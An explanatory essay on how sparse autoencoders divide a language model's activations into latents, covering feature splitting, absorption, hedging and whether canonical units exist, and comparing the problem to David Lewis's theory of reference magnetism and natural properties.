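# Reference magnetism and the granularity of sparse autoencoder features

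## Sparse autoencoders, natural properties and the question of level

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, hoping to break that activity into parts a person can name. Reference magnetism is the thesis, from the philosophy of language, that words and thoughts refer more easily to properties that mark real similarities between things than to other properties. The thesis matters for SAEs because a larger autoencoder divides the parts that a smaller one finds, and it is unclear which division, if any, belongs to the network under study.

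Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, ran into this difficulty when they trained SAEs of several sizes on a very small language model. The smallest SAE had 512 units, or latents. One of them seemed to activate on every token (the short piece of text a model handles at one step) of base64 strings. Base64 encodes arbitrary data, such as email attachments, as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, three latents activated on base64 strings. One activated mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the third until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. It was activating on base64 strings that encode ordinary ASCII text, and none of the top examples for the other two latents decoded to such text.

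The finer distinctions are useful for prediction. The tokenizer would have merged adjacent digits into one token, so a lone digit suggests that the next token is not a digit. The digit latent raises the probability of further digits much less than the letter latent does, as one would expect if the network uses this information. But base64 text as a whole is also a good category, and the same research group had earlier found a single neuron for it in other language models. The network might represent the broad category, the narrower categories of letters in base64, digits in base64 and encoded ASCII, or all of them. It might also represent something finer still, since a dictionary of 16,384 latents has well over three for base64.

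### Activations, directions and superposition

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token it processes. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, so its activation vector has 512 entries and can be pictured as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across neurons, such as one neuron going up while another goes down by half as much. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) start from the hypothesis that networks represent meaningful concepts as such directions.

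Many single neurons, the more obvious place to look, respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Any further directions must overlap with some of the others. The overlap causes interference, so measuring the vector along one direction also picks up a little of the directions that overlap with it.

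Shi and colleagues work through a small example that shows why a network can do this with little error. Suppose two features, each either on (1) or off (0), have to share a single number h. Let h be the first minus the second. Then h = 1 means that only the first is on, h = −1 means that only the second is on, and h = 0 means that neither is on or both are. Only the case where both are on causes an error. If each feature is on independently one time in a hundred, both are on one time in ten thousand, so the code is nearly perfect. Recovering the features does require a nonlinear step, such as treating negative numbers as zero. A purely linear decoder explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

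Neurons that respond to more than one feature do not by themselves prove superposition. If two features lie along perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions do not overlap and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as overlapping feature directions from which some decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. If real networks store features this way, counting neurons will not reveal how many features there are.

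### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector x with n entries, expands it into a longer list f with m entries, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. The first step is the encoder:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

Here c is a learned offset with n entries, which the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. E is a matrix of learned weights with m rows, one for each latent. The m entries of b shift each latent's threshold for activating, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results f₁, f₂, …, fₘ are the activation values of the m latents. The second step, the decoder, adds up directions:

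x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The vector x̂ (read "x-hat") is the reconstruction, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, an arrow of length one in the original space of n dimensions. The whole collection of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the data:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

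The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total latent activity at a rate λ that the researcher picks. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread each vector over thousands of latents. Every dᵢ must have length one because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activation values and lengthening the directions to compensate. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by including the length of each direction in the penalty.

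The loss does not refer to base64 or any other property of text, or to what the network does next with x. Because training ignores a latent's downstream effects, Bricken and colleagues can use those effects as an independent check. When they set a latent for Arabic script to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse, which is evidence that the direction plays a role in the network's computation and does not merely summarise the data.

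The researcher also sets m, the dictionary size, before training. Bricken and colleagues used sizes from 512 to 131,072. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. They looked for the combination of dictionary size and training time that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, and found that the best size kept rising as computation increased. This is a sensible way to use computing time, but it gives no reason to think that the model has that many features. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

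Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish the dictionary size from the unknown number of features. They call the units of an SAE latents, because researchers still have to establish whether a latent corresponds to a feature of the model. Bricken, Templeton and their co-authors call the units features. Shi and colleagues' stricter usage is better here. A latent is a unit of the SAE with an activation value and a decoder direction, while a feature is a property of the input that the network represents and that the latent supposedly corresponds to.

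### Green, grue and what a word refers to

Philosophers often use the property grue to show how hard it is to determine which property a word stands for. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. If t is in the future, every emerald anyone has observed so far is both green and grue.

Green things nevertheless resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. David Lewis made this contrast central to metaphysics in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), and in his technical sense of the word, green is more "natural" than grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, those who use the word this way take naturalness to be objective, so green would have been more natural than grue even if no intelligent life had existed. They also think it comes in degrees.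 Being made entirely of carbon dioxide molecules is more natural than being a cappuccino, though a property can rank fairly low and still be well worth talking about. Properties near the bottom are often called "gerrymandered", after electoral districts with contrived borders. Many philosophers reject the ranking, some because they find it too unclear to use and others because they suspect that it projects human concerns onto the world.

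Lewis needed the ranking because his account allows so many properties. He identified properties with sets of possible things, so any collection of them, however miscellaneous, has a corresponding property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis’s Metaphysics* quotes him as writing that properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well."

That generosity creates a problem for reference, the relation between a word and the thing or property it stands for. Suppose use alone fixed reference, so that a word stood for whatever made most of what speakers say with it true. Now take speakers who, before t, have called emeralds and grass "green". Everything they have said about the things they observed is true whether their word means green or grue, so there would be no fact about which property they meant. The word's reference would be indeterminate,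 which is worse than being unknown because there would be nothing to discover.

Lewis proposes that a correct interpretation best balances fitting the way people use their words with assigning natural properties to those words. The word "green" therefore refers to green rather than grue, although both fit its use. If two interpretations tie for best, both are admissible, and reference is indeterminate to that extent.

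A reference magnet is a property that becomes a word's referent because it best combines naturalness and fit with the word's use. It is equally important that Lewis did not claim every word has exactly one referent. Weighing fit against naturalness requires its own theory, and he offered the simple version as a simplification close enough to the truth for his argument.

### Two questions about a latent

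A similar puzzle arises when we replace the speaker's word with an SAE latent. Which property in the world does a given latent, neuron or direction represent? This is the content question, and it is harder than it looks even for base64. Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between the letter latent and a score for how much a string looks like a random run of base64 characters. They attributed most of the shortfall to the score being too broad. Hexadecimal strings, made of digits and the letters A to F, also score highly, but a different latent responds to them. "A string of characters from the base64 alphabet" and "base64 text" name different properties, although they sound equivalent, and the latent corresponds more closely to the second.

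The unit question is which latents, neurons or directions are the network's own representing parts. Someone could know exactly what the letter latent responds to and still doubt that the network has any part corresponding to it. Bricken and colleagues raise this doubt themselves, and are agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. As a precaution, they chose an encoder about as powerful as one of the network's own layers, because they feared that a stronger algorithm would extract features the network itself cannot access.

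A second model trained from different random starting values has a counterpart of the letter latent, with a correlation of 0.85. This counts against the latent being an accident of one training run. It is weak evidence about level, though, because the dictionaries compared were the same size, and the broad latent also recurs, with a counterpart in the base64 neuron of the earlier models.

A preference for natural properties might help with either question, but in quite different ways. For content, the proposal is to treat the latent as a word and assign it the most natural property that fits its activations and effects. To settle the units, one would have to compare whole dictionaries, perhaps by how natural the contents of their latents are, and take the best one to be the network's own vocabulary. The toy theory doesn't cover this second use, because it starts with a list of expressions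 and looks for their referents. With an SAE, the list itself is in dispute, and it depends partly on the researcher's choice of m.

### Two ways to be wrong

An answer to the content question can be wrong because it is gerrymandered. Suppose someone proposes that the broad latent represents base64 text in documents written before 2050 and Hebrew script in later ones. No one would believe this, but it agrees with the ordinary label on every document run through the model so far. The Arabic-script latent is a less contrived case. It is a good detector, since Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. But in a random sample it was inactive on the prefix that spells the definite article ("al-"), and a second Arabic latent was active in exactly those places. Strictly, then, "Arabic script except for the definite article" fits the first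 latent better than "Arabic script" does. The exception may belong in the content, or it may be a quirk of how the SAE divided Arabic script between the two latents. A preference for natural properties would favour the simpler label.

The other mistake is to name a sensible property at the wrong level of generality. "Encoded data", "base64 text" and "letters in base64 text" all name sensible properties, so labelling the letter latent "base64 text" is not a grue-like mistake. Ordinary evidence is more useful for catching this kind of error. The letter latent is mostly inactive on digits, which shows that "base64 text" is too broad, whereas inspecting emeralds before t cannot distinguish green from grue.

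This help is limited because activation comes in degrees. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The latent looks specific to one bridge if we set a high cut-off for activation, but "landmark" begins to look like a better label as we lower it. The researchers suggest several explanations. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, the latent may activate most for central examples and weakly for related ideas, or the SAE may have separated the features imperfectly. On the first explanation, the narrow label is probably right and the weak activations reflect low confidence that the bridge is present. The second makes the broad label more plausible.

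Even a perfect set of labels would not settle the question of level. "Base64 text" can be the right label for the latent in the small dictionary, and "letters in base64 text" the right label for its successor in the larger one, yet the two dictionaries divide the same network differently. Green against grue is an easy case for Lewis because grue is plainly the worse candidate. It is much less obvious that base64 text is either more or less natural than the letters in it.

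## How features change as the dictionary grows

As the dictionary grew, Bricken and colleagues found that several more specific latents replaced their base64 latent, which they called feature splitting. They conjectured that splitting has an end point, an idealised set of "true features" that an SAE of unlimited size would return. Similar true features have similar directions, so a dictionary with too few latents covers each cluster of them with one broad latent. On this view, larger dictionaries come closer to the full set of true features. The question of level would then have a straightforward answer, because the network's own features would be the ones that remained when nothing split any further.

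Later work has made this hard to believe. Larger dictionaries pick up things that smaller ones miss, but they also divide concepts in ways that depend more on the SAE's training than on the network.

### Finer latents and missing ones

Some splits follow differences that affect the network's predictions. In the smallest dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. This latent raises the probability of general nouns such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384 latents, one for "the" in machine-learning text raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra and topology does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". But latents both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so grouping the narrow latents will not always recover the broad ones.

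Templeton and colleagues also saw splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet. A single latent for San Francisco in the dictionary of 1 million latents became two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing related to earthquakes among the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary, so splitting does not explain this group.

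Chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent of their own, while those that appear rarely did not. Cities, animals and foods followed the same pattern. A concept had about an even chance of having its own latent once its frequency reached roughly one over the number of latents that ever activate. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a billion such latents to have an even chance of including one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Because a concept's frequency is a property of the text, the concepts that have latents at a given dictionary size need not be the ones most basic to the network.

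Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They add that a missing latent does not imply missing information, because a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state would together identify New York City. An SAE can therefore encode the same fact with one specific latent or two general ones.

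### Moving latents between dictionaries

These examples left it unclear how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much just divides the smaller dictionary's features more finely. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

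They trained eight SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The activations came from layer 8 of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The smallest SAE had 768 latents, as many as the vector has entries, and each of the others had twice as many as the one before. All eight used the same weight on the sparsity penalty, so dictionary size was the main thing that varied.

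| Dictionary size | Latents active per token (average) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

From 3,072 latents upwards, the number active on a token hardly changes. The error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, by a little less each time, and doesn't stop falling at any size. The researchers also used two ready-made SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The error fell from 1.72 with the smaller SAE to 1.59 with the larger one.

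To find out where the improvement comes from, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call SAE stitching. The hybrid rebuilds an activation vector as

x̂ = c + (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) + (g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …)

The first bracket contains the latents kept from the smaller SAE, with their activation values f and directions d. The second contains the latents taken from the larger one, with values g and directions e. The offset c is an average of the two SAEs' offsets, weighted by how many latents each contributes. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it raises the error, the latent probably duplicates information already in the hybrid, making the reconstruction overshoot.

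Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers sorted them by direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller one. In GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if this value was below 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees), and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. For Gemma they set the threshold at 0.4, because added latents stopped helping and began to hurt at about that value.

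Bussmann and Leask give the counts for the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier report on the same experiments. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 were novel, and 628 of these lowered the error when added individually to the smaller one. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 raised the error and 281 lowered it. The threshold is therefore much better at identifying latents that help than latents that do not. Bussmann and Leask admit that it is somewhat arbitrary, and Shi and colleagues object that it divides a continuous range of similarities in two. But the case for incompleteness does not depend much on the exact threshold, since almost every novel latent lowered the error. Adding all 657 together reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%.

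One of the novel latents activates on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary is a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", with a cosine similarity of only 0.35. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher when the "make sure" latent is active than when it is inactive, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. One would expect this difference if the smaller SAE lacks a latent for the phrase.

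Reconstruction latents need different treatment because the smaller dictionary already has a version of them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose directions were similar enough, forming small groups with latents from both dictionaries. In each group, they then replaced the latents from the smaller dictionary with those from the larger one. They could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by first adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups. Adding novel latents raised the number of latents active on a token, while swapping groups usually lowered it because the larger dictionary encodes similar information more sparsely.

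The effect of swapping on the error is less clear. When describing the whole sequence, Leask and colleagues report that both steps reduce the error on average, but in their separate analysis of swaps they find that swaps generally increase it. They do not explain the difference, though a few large improvements could outweigh many small losses. Either way, the main benefit of the reconstruction latents is sparsity.

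In ordinary splitting, one broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bussmann and Leask describe a weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary that becomes separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-latent dictionary. But surprisingly, some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, as though the SAE had combined them.

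### Taking latents apart

If a latent is a combination, it should be possible to decompose it. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It reconstructs each direction from a few meta-latents.

A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, trained on the 49,152 directions of the second-largest GPT-2 dictionary, used about four meta-latents on average for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for rugby broke into sports activities, sports leagues, references to Ireland, and words beginning with R. The meta-latents for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

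To check that these examples were typical, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. They then showed it the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly sampled latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also point in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest counterpart in an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore close to sums of latents that a smaller dictionary would contain.

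The decomposition is only approximate, since the meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the directions. Some of the unexplained variance may be exactly what separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE works on decoder weights alone. Nobody showed that the network combines "scientist" and "German" when it processes Einstein's name, or that changing those parts would change its output in the expected way. Someone also chose the meta-SAE's dictionary size, so there is no more reason to think its meta-latents are indivisible than the latents of any other SAE. The experiment is good evidence that latents in the larger dictionary are often divisible, but much weaker evidence about what the ultimate parts would be.

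### Why the loss favours combinations

Leask and colleagues use a toy example to explain why an SAE would combine latents that it could have kept separate. In the example, a network represents an object's colour (red, green or blue) and shape (circle, square or triangle). A small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one.

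The second arrangement has a lower loss. Suppose the six directions for colours and shapes are perpendicular and of length one, and a blue square produces the sum of "blue" and "square". The six-latent SAE rebuilds this vector with two activation values of 1, so its sparsity penalty is 2λ. The nine-latent SAE has a direction for blue squares, so it rebuilds the same vector, which has length √2, with one activation value of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the losses differ only in the sparsity penalty.

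Although the nine latents lower the loss, they carry no more information than the six, and they hide what a blue square and a blue circle have in common. With ten colours and ten shapes, the loss would still be lower for 100 combined latents than for 20 separate ones, because it has no term for the number of latents. Measuring description length would penalise the extra latents, because it counts the bits needed to state the dictionary as well as the data.

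A larger dictionary can lower an SAE's loss even when there are no combinations to represent. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one for each cloud. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two, at every tested penalty weight up to about 7. Splitting could therefore occur in a real network even when there are no finer categories to find.

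### Broad and narrow latents in one dictionary

Even a large dictionary should not contain both levels, such as a latent for base64 text alongside latents for its letters and digits, if it minimises the loss. Dorrell (2026) shows why mathematically in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. His example is a latent for dogs and a latent for labradors, where the second is active only when the first is.

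He derives a condition that any two latents must satisfy if no small change to their activations can lower the loss. In a simple case with latents A and B, B is 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 on the rest. Subtracting B's average, p, and dividing by p gives a rescaled value of −1 when B is off and (1 − p)/p when it is on. If θ is the angle between the two decoder directions, −cos θ must lie in the range that B's rescaled value covers on the tokens where A is off.

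Most pairs, including separate categories such as mammals and fish, meet this condition easily. If B is sometimes on and sometimes off while A is off, the range extends from −1 to (1 − p)/p. The upper end is at least 1 if B is active on no more than half of all tokens (p ≤ 1/2). A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so any angle between the directions then meets the condition.

The condition is almost impossible to meet if A is the dog latent and B is the labrador latent. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. This requires cos θ = 1, which means both latents point in the same direction and are really one latent. A broad latent and a narrower one that falls wholly within it therefore cannot both remain as separate latents.

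An SAE can avoid activating both a dog latent and a labrador latent on labradors in two ways. In feature splitting, it replaces the dog latent with one latent for each breed. In absorption, it keeps a dog latent that doesn't activate on labradors, which have their own latent. Both produce mutually exclusive latents, and Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with one extra category for dogs that are none of the other listed kinds.

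He tested the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using the kind of web text it was trained on. He found no violations among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, which give about 14 million pairs. The condition can fail, since the same SAE produced violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent that responds to French loan words in English was active almost everywhere, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active, so the two became a broad and a narrow latent.

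If a larger dictionary has no broad base64 latent, that is very weak evidence that the network has no representation of base64 text in general. An SAE that minimises this loss would drop the broad latent even if the network always used both the broad feature and the narrower ones.

Dorrell's theory also casts doubt on the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues about an unlimited dictionary. If an activation vector makes two latents active, the SAE can point a spare latent directly at that vector and reconstruct the vector with less total activity, as it did for the blue square. Repeating this leads to a dictionary with one latent for every data point, and Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, such a dictionary reaches the lowest possible loss.

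Splitting can stop sooner if many data points lie along the same ray, meaning the same direction from the SAE's offset, because one latent can represent them all. In a simulation with points arranged in a cross, Dorrell gave an SAE 30 latents and it used only four, one for each arm. Activations in a language model are unlikely to line up this neatly. If few of them share a ray, an unlimited dictionary would be close to a list of the training data. The result assumes an idealised SAE that always finds the best activation values. An ordinary encoder has only a single layer and may not be able to isolate every data point.

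### Absorption and hedging in practice

The mechanism behind absorption is simple enough to follow in a small calculation. Shi and colleagues give a version that they attribute to Chanin and colleagues. Let the dog and labrador directions be perpendicular, so that a labrador produces the sum of the two. With separate latents, the total activity on a labrador is 2. The SAE can shift an amount δ of the dog direction into the labrador latent, which lowers the dog latent's activation on labradors to 1 − δ. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the total activity is now 2 − δ. When δ reaches 1, the dog latent is silent on labradors. (This version lets the labrador latent's direction grow longer than one. If it has to stay at length one, the final total is √2 instead of 1, which is still a saving.)

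Chanin and colleagues found a real example in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well, but it was inactive on the word "short". Another latent, apparently for the word "short", was active there. When they set it to zero, the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to its average score for the wrong ones, dropped by more than 6. Zeroing any other latent changed the score by less than 0.5. So the latent for "short" had also taken over the information that the word begins with S.

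Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35, and it rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Shi and colleagues advise some caution about the figure. The measurement depends on three hand-set thresholds and has no estimated false-positive rate, and the tests covered only the first letters of words. Absorption may also explain why the Arabic-script latent does not activate on the definite article.

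Dictionaries that are too small have a different problem, called hedging. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, it can reduce the reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together into one latent. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term of the loss, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. Hedging gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, so choosing a medium size is a compromise between the two distortions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that an SAE also mixes correlated features when too few latents are allowed to be active, and they think that many commonly used SAEs allow too few.

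Shi and colleagues also point out that when hedging merges two features into one latent, the merge is a mistake only if the network keeps those features separate. If the network merges them too, the SAE is describing it correctly. Reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Changing the random seed

An SAE starts training from random values. To check how much these affect the result, Leask and colleagues repeated the training with different starting values and everything else unchanged. They found that 94% of the latents in one dictionary had a counterpart in another of the same size with a cosine similarity above 0.7. In a harder test, Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two separately trained language models. The activity of a typical latent in one dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with that of its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for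 the models' neurons.

As with the letter latent, this is weak evidence about the level of granularity. If blue squares get their own latent in one run, they will probably get one in the next.

Agreement between runs also depends on what the SAE is trained to do. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared the standard loss with two alternatives. The first fed the SAE's reconstruction back into GPT-2 Small and penalised any change in the model's predictions, without requiring the reconstruction to resemble the original vector. The second also penalised changes to the activations in later layers. Latents were similar across seeds for SAEs trained with the standard loss or the second alternative, but quite different for SAEs trained on predictions alone. Many different dictionaries can apparently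 preserve the network's outputs when training doesn't also constrain its intermediate activations.

In the same comparison, a standard SAE at layer 6 had about 69 latents active on each token and 26,000 working latents in all. An SAE of the second kind damaged the model's predictions slightly less, with about 37 active and 15,000 in all. The standard SAE's directions were also more tightly clustered, which suggests more splitting. Shi and colleagues single out an extreme case from this work, in which a standard SAE devoted 593 latents to a direction that had no effect on the output after the first token of a text, while an SAE trained on the model's output devoted two. A fair amount of the splitting in standard dictionaries may therefore describe variation in the activations that the network uses little.

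Even when most latents recur across training runs, some do not. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, suggests that absorption is partly responsible, because different runs can learn different ways of absorbing one latent into another when those ways give nearly the same loss. According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that fail to recur have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns. As a group, however, these latents occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, although their individual directions within it differ.

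### Whether there are canonical units to find

The evidence from Leask and colleagues suggests that none of the dictionary sizes they tested is both complete and atomic. Small dictionaries lack information that latents from larger ones can supply, and large dictionaries have latents that can be decomposed. The evidence is less direct for some sizes, because they decomposed the latents of only one dictionary and had no larger dictionary to test whether the one with 98,304 latents was missing information, although the steady fall in error gives no reason to think it complete. They also studied only two fairly small language models and did not include SAEs with millions of latents, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

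A network may have canonical units even if an SAE doesn't find them. In the example of colours and shapes, the network has six by stipulation, but a large enough SAE returns nine latents. The mismatch is entirely due to the SAE. The example doesn't support the existence of canonical units in real networks either, because its six features were chosen in advance. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they recommend looking for them by other methods. Hierarchical dictionaries are one candidate, though some researchers doubt that single directions are the right kind of unit at all.

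Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. They tried to predict properties such as the sentiment of an Amazon review or the language of a text from a single latent, and the best size varied across the eight datasets they used. In a second test, they removed the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether this left the model's other concepts intact. Larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size. The advice is sensible for someone who wants to detect sentiment, but it does not answer the unit question, since the most useful dictionary for a task need not consist of the network's own parts.

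## How Lewis's theory selects a referent

Whichever dictionary researchers train, they still have to work out what each latent represents. Lewis's theory addresses the corresponding question of what each word in a language refers to. An interpretation assigns an object to every name and a set of objects to every predicate (a word like "green" that is true of some things and not of others). The theory ranks whole interpretations, and a word refers to whatever the best one assigns to it.

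### When fit is the only requirement

Suppose again that the right interpretation is whichever one makes speakers' beliefs true. This explains how a single new word gets its referent, but not how the older words got theirs. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) imagines a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever did certain things. The words in the detective's description already have referents, so they determine who the new name refers to, if anyone did those things.

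One could treat the entire vocabulary in the same way. On this view, which Lewis calls global descriptivism, all words get their referents together, from whichever interpretation makes the speakers' total theory true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that this makes it far too easy for a theory to be true. Any consistent theory has a model, which is a collection of objects (they could be numbers) with an assignment of referents that makes every sentence of the theory true. Sider explains in *Lewis on Naturalness* that if the model has as many objects as the physical world does, we can pair them off one to one and let each word stand for the physical partners of whatever it stood for in the model. The theory is then true of the physical world, no matter what that world is like.

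If the only constraint on reference were that it make the theory true, a consistent theory could be wrong about little except how many things exist. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory, one that passes every empirical test, might be false. Lewis found this unbelievable and inferred that something else must also constrain reference.

Putnam had a general reply to proposals of this kind. If someone says that a word has to refer to the thing that causes speakers to use it, Putnam treats this as one more sentence to add to the total theory, which an interpretation can make true by giving the word "causes" a suitably odd referent. Lewis answers that an interpretation must satisfy the constraint itself, not just make a sentence about it true. Reinterpreting "causes" does not create a causal relation between a word and an object. He concedes that this answer won't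 win a debate against an opponent who keeps asking what its words refer to, but it can still be correct.

### A permutation with three objects

A simpler argument starts from the ordinary interpretation and reassigns its referents. Suppose a language has three names, a, b and c, and one predicate, G, which ordinarily means "green". The world contains an emerald, a leaf and a ruby. The permutation φ takes the emerald to the leaf, the leaf to the ruby and the ruby to the emerald, and the argument applies φ to every referent.

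| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| a | the emerald | the leaf |
| b | the leaf | the ruby |
| c | the ruby | the emerald |
| G | the emerald and the leaf | the leaf and the ruby |

On both the ordinary and the permuted interpretation, "a is G" and "b is G" are true and "c is G" is false. On the permuted one, the name a refers to the leaf, which is in the new set for G, and c refers to the emerald, which is not. Sentences such as "something is G" and "exactly two things are G" also keep their truth values. In a simple language like this one, every sentence keeps its truth value under any permutation φ, because a name that referred to x now refers to φ(x), and a predicate that applied to x now applies to φ(x).

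Putnam's construction is more drastic, because it can also make false beliefs true. If the speakers insist that c is G and a and b are not, we would ordinarily say they are wrong about the colours of all three objects. But if we keep the ordinary referents of the names and let G stand for the ruby alone, everything they say is true.

Williams (2011) explains in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* that a permuted interpretation can also match the truth conditions of sentences, meaning the possible situations in which each would be true. Requiring an interpretation to get these right therefore doesn't help. The predicate only needs a rule instead of a list. Suppose G applies to a thing if the object that φ takes to that thing is green. Then G applies to the leaf in exactly the situations where the emerald is green, so "a is G" has its ordinary truth conditions even though a refers to the leaf.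 Williams points out that the same method could make "that puffin" refer to a small furry creature orbiting Alpha Centauri.

### Eligibility and the length of definitions

In both *New Work for a Theory of Universals* and *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis adds the constraint that more natural things and classes are more "eligible" to be referents, and he weighs this eligibility against fit. He credits the basic idea to G. H. Merrill, but treats eligibility as a matter of degree, while Merrill had made it all-or-nothing. Lewis's example of a poor candidate is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. It is still somewhat eligible, since he has just referred to it. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The class of grue things is less eligible still,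 but far more eligible than a completely miscellaneous class.

Lewis holds that an interpretation has to do well on balance, counting both the eligibility of the referents and the truth of what people say. Assigning a property of quarks to the word "cat" would gain a little eligibility but make nearly everything people say about cats false. So people could have words for sticks and cats long before they had any for the properties of quarks, even if the most natural properties are the ones physicists study, such as mass and charge.

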